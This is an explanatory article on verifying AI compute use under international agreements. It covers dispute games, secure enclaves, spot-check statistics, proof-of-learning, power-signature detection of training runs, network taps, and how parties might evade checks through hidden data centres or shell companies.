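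Even then, the dispute itself could leak the model's weights. Suppose a model has 405 billion weights and the disputed operator uses a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns. That matrix holds 268 million weights, or 0.07 percent of the model. If the referee sits outside the sealed room, a dishonest cluster could extract the whole model in about 1,500 disputes by lying about a different matrix each time. The referee should therefore sit inside the room, or the game should continue until the dispute narrows to a single multiplication, which exposes only a few numbers. Cankaya notes that even a deliberate fault can leak one bit by stopping a verdict, so the parties should agree in advance how many faults they will tolerate.

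A more basic limitation of a neutral cluster is its size. Repeating a 90-day run in 90 days takes about as much computing power as the host used. Baker and colleagues envisage small trusted clusters, and Cankaya suggests that three server racks might be enough. Clusters of that size can check samples or settle a dispute about one step, but they can't act as the second trainer in Verde.

Inspectors may also distrust the chips in the cluster, particularly if they have to use the host's own type. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host could convert its code to run on the inspectors' hardware. Inspectors could also emulate the host's chips, but an expert they interviewed estimated that this would cost around 10,000 times as much as running the real ones. That cost would be acceptable for one disputed operator but not for a training run.

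Another way to keep the weights secret is to run the check on the host's own machines inside an enclave, a protected environment that a chip provides. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains how this works for evaluations. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to derive a private signing key. The chip hashes every layer of software as it loads and signs a report of the hashes. Before sending any data, each party independently checks the manufacturer's certificate, compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to, and confirms that the report contains a fresh random number it chose.

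Both parties still have to trust the manufacturer of the secure enclave and the chip's security. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in enclave technologies from Intel and AMD alone. They also doubt that a state would trust chips from a rival's supply chain. Enclaves may be good enough for two companies that buy from the same supplier, but a treaty between the United States and China would need stronger assurance. The parties could run the same work in enclaves from two manufacturers and use a dispute game if the hashes differed, so that a flaw in one manufacturer's chips would not decide the result.

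### What random spot checks catch

If a share p of the records is false and inspectors check k of them at random, they find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The required number of checks hardly depends on the total number of records, so sampling works particularly well for large inference services. In Cankaya's example, inspectors check 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens a day from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The raw computation would occupy about three server processors. Emulating the GPU's rounding would raise this to at least 30, which is still very little computation compared with the service itself.

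Even a less than near-certain chance of detection may deter a host that wants to remain in the agreement. If 1 percent of its records are false in every audit period, two audits of 100 records each have an 87 percent chance of catching it. The host may lose the whole agreement if it is caught once.

But if a host alters one training step out of a million, a random sample of 100 steps has only a 0.01 percent chance of including it. Inspectors would have to repeat half the run for an even chance of finding it, which would cost about $50 million in the earlier example. A dispute game finds the step with certainty, but an honest party must repeat the whole run, which costs twice as much. Spot checks therefore work better for violations that require a lot of computing, such as serving a banned model to millions of people.

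### Proof-of-learning and forged training histories

Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, is an earlier form of spot check for training. The trainer saves checkpoints and a list of the data used between them, and a verifier replays selected intervals of training. Since ordinary training isn't bitwise reproducible, the verifier accepts a replay that ends close enough to the trainer's checkpoint. *OVIG* objects that many of these checks reduce an interval to a single number, the distance between the two end states.

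Researchers soon looked for ways to forge a training record. As Baker and colleagues recount, a trainer can splice together parts of different runs, so that only the joins are false. It can also choose the data, their order or the initial weights so that training appears to produce a model it obtained some other way. In 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed making the initial weights and data order verifiably random, and testing whether each checkpoint has memorised the most recent training data, as a real one should.

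These defences block the known attacks, but they have been tested only in limited experiments. Training data also cannot be put in a fixed random order when a model generates it while learning, as in much reinforcement learning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists proof-of-learning among the methods that need research and development.

A dispute game can catch a training record spliced together from two runs if an honest party repeats the run. Suppose a trainer submits a record of 100 intervals that joins the first half of one run to the second half of another. Checking ten random intervals would find the join only 10 percent of the time. An honest party that trains from the agreed start would get different weights after the join, and the game would lead the referee to it.

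A dispute game does not help if the declared program is itself a trick. Baker and colleagues describe training code that overwrites the weights with numbers hidden in the data. Everyone who runs this program gets the same result, so nobody has anything to dispute. The game checks only whether the declared work gives the claimed result. Baker and colleagues therefore ask separately whether anyone could have produced the declaration without really training the model.

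One remedy is to restrict what counts as training code. For example, the rules could require each step to calculate an update from the gradients and add it to the old weights. Inspectors could then replace the host's backward pass with their own and check whether the gradients match. The sides have to agree on such rules before the run, because a referee can only enforce the program it was given.

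### Totals that do not match the declaration

A correct result doesn't show how much computing the host used to get it. Compute accounting compares a data centre's capacity with the declared work to check whether any capacity is unaccounted for.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, and its operator declares one run of 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. The data centre had 7.2 million chip-hours available in that time. If the chips worked at 40 percent of their maximum speed, the run took 6.9 million chip-hours, nearly all of the total. At 50 percent, it took only 5.6 million, and the remaining 1.6 million would be enough for a secret run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

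Cautious inspectors would assume a speed of 50 percent, but an honest host that reached only 40 percent could not then account for 1.6 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such hosts reach the assumed speed, with compensation if necessary.

Inspectors can also estimate the number of operations from power readings, but chips often do the same calculation twice. During training, it can be quicker to recompute an intermediate result than to fetch it from memory. Suppose a developer declares 10²⁵ operations and inspectors estimate 1.5 × 10²⁵ from the power readings. By the usual estimate, a training step takes two operations per parameter per token for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two more, which raises the total by a third, to 1.33 × 10²⁵, and explains two thirds of the gap.

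The other 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations could be further recomputation, a failed attempt or a secret run about 400 times the size of Gensyn's. A dispute game can't distinguish these cases, because the final weights are the same in each. The parties could limit recomputation or require the host to declare it, and inspectors could then compare the declared total with the readings.

### Runs that nobody declares

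Power readings can also reveal training in a data centre whose operator claims to run only inference. The chips in a large training run alternate about once a second between heavy computing and exchanging results, so power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations with two power readings a second, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs that no one had tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

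Of eight disguises tested, the most effective was to vary the amount of work greatly from step to step. It hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute windows, but over a whole day the meter still caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, training with this disguise needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same quality. The results depend on a simulated data centre, and other work with a regular rhythm could cause false alarms.

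Researchers have taken real measurements on single machines. Kimpson and colleagues cite a study that used sensors built into the chips to identify training with 98 percent accuracy, though accuracy was only 43 to 87 percent in the hardest disguised cases. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses current measured at an NVIDIA H200 GPU to check declared work.

Another approach uses network taps to make it hard to get the results of a secret run out of the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes also rewriting the parts of each network message that could carry hidden data. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at a data centre's boundary would add less than 0.01 percent to its upfront cost.

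Inspectors must also look for hidden data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for AI agreements, three of which include re-running. They conclude that as dangerous models need less computing power, finding hidden computing power will be the first task to become impractical. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. If each chip ran at 40 percent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, 10,000 of them could complete 10²⁵ operations in 29 days.

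Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory rather than search for buildings. Chips already in use are harder to trace. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Some of the rest belong to smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

### Where false identities matter

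In a treaty among five states, each state can register one claim and cannot add fake participants. The honest side faces at most four false claims, and refuting each one takes about 1 percent of a run, so it can answer them all at once without a tournament. The referee can also limit how many challenges each state makes per year, which stops a known rival from causing endless delays. Neither rule would work on an open network, where anyone can return under a new name.

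The treaty still has to count independent parties rather than named ones. Cankaya's worst case treats a government and all its domestic companies as one colluding party. If a company under the host's control supplied the third cluster in his design, the inspectors would in effect have only two parties to compare.

Sybil attacks become a problem again when the agreement depends on people or companies whose identity is uncertain. If inspectors hired an open computing market to repeat a run, the host could offer machines under other names and confirm its own false result. An attacker could also send thousands of invented reports through a channel for anonymous accusations to keep the inspectors busy. Baker and colleagues want anonymous reporting but also regular meetings between inspectors and staff, which would help show that a report came from a real employee.

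Shell companies allow a different kind of Sybil attack, in which the false identities make no claims. Suppose a treaty exempts owners of fewer than 2,000 chips. A developer with 20,000 chips could divide them among 20 companies of 1,000 chips each and then train one model across all of them, if its training software works over slow connections. A dispute game would never start, because none of the companies would have declared a run.

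A register that tracks each chip can expose shell companies more easily than one that lists owners, since a developer can create companies for almost nothing but can't create chips. Inspectors could also check who really controls a buyer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes comparing a buyer's declared use of its chips with its line of business, and estimating a chip's location from how quickly it responds to known servers. These checks would do more against shell companies than any rule for pairing claims in a tournament.
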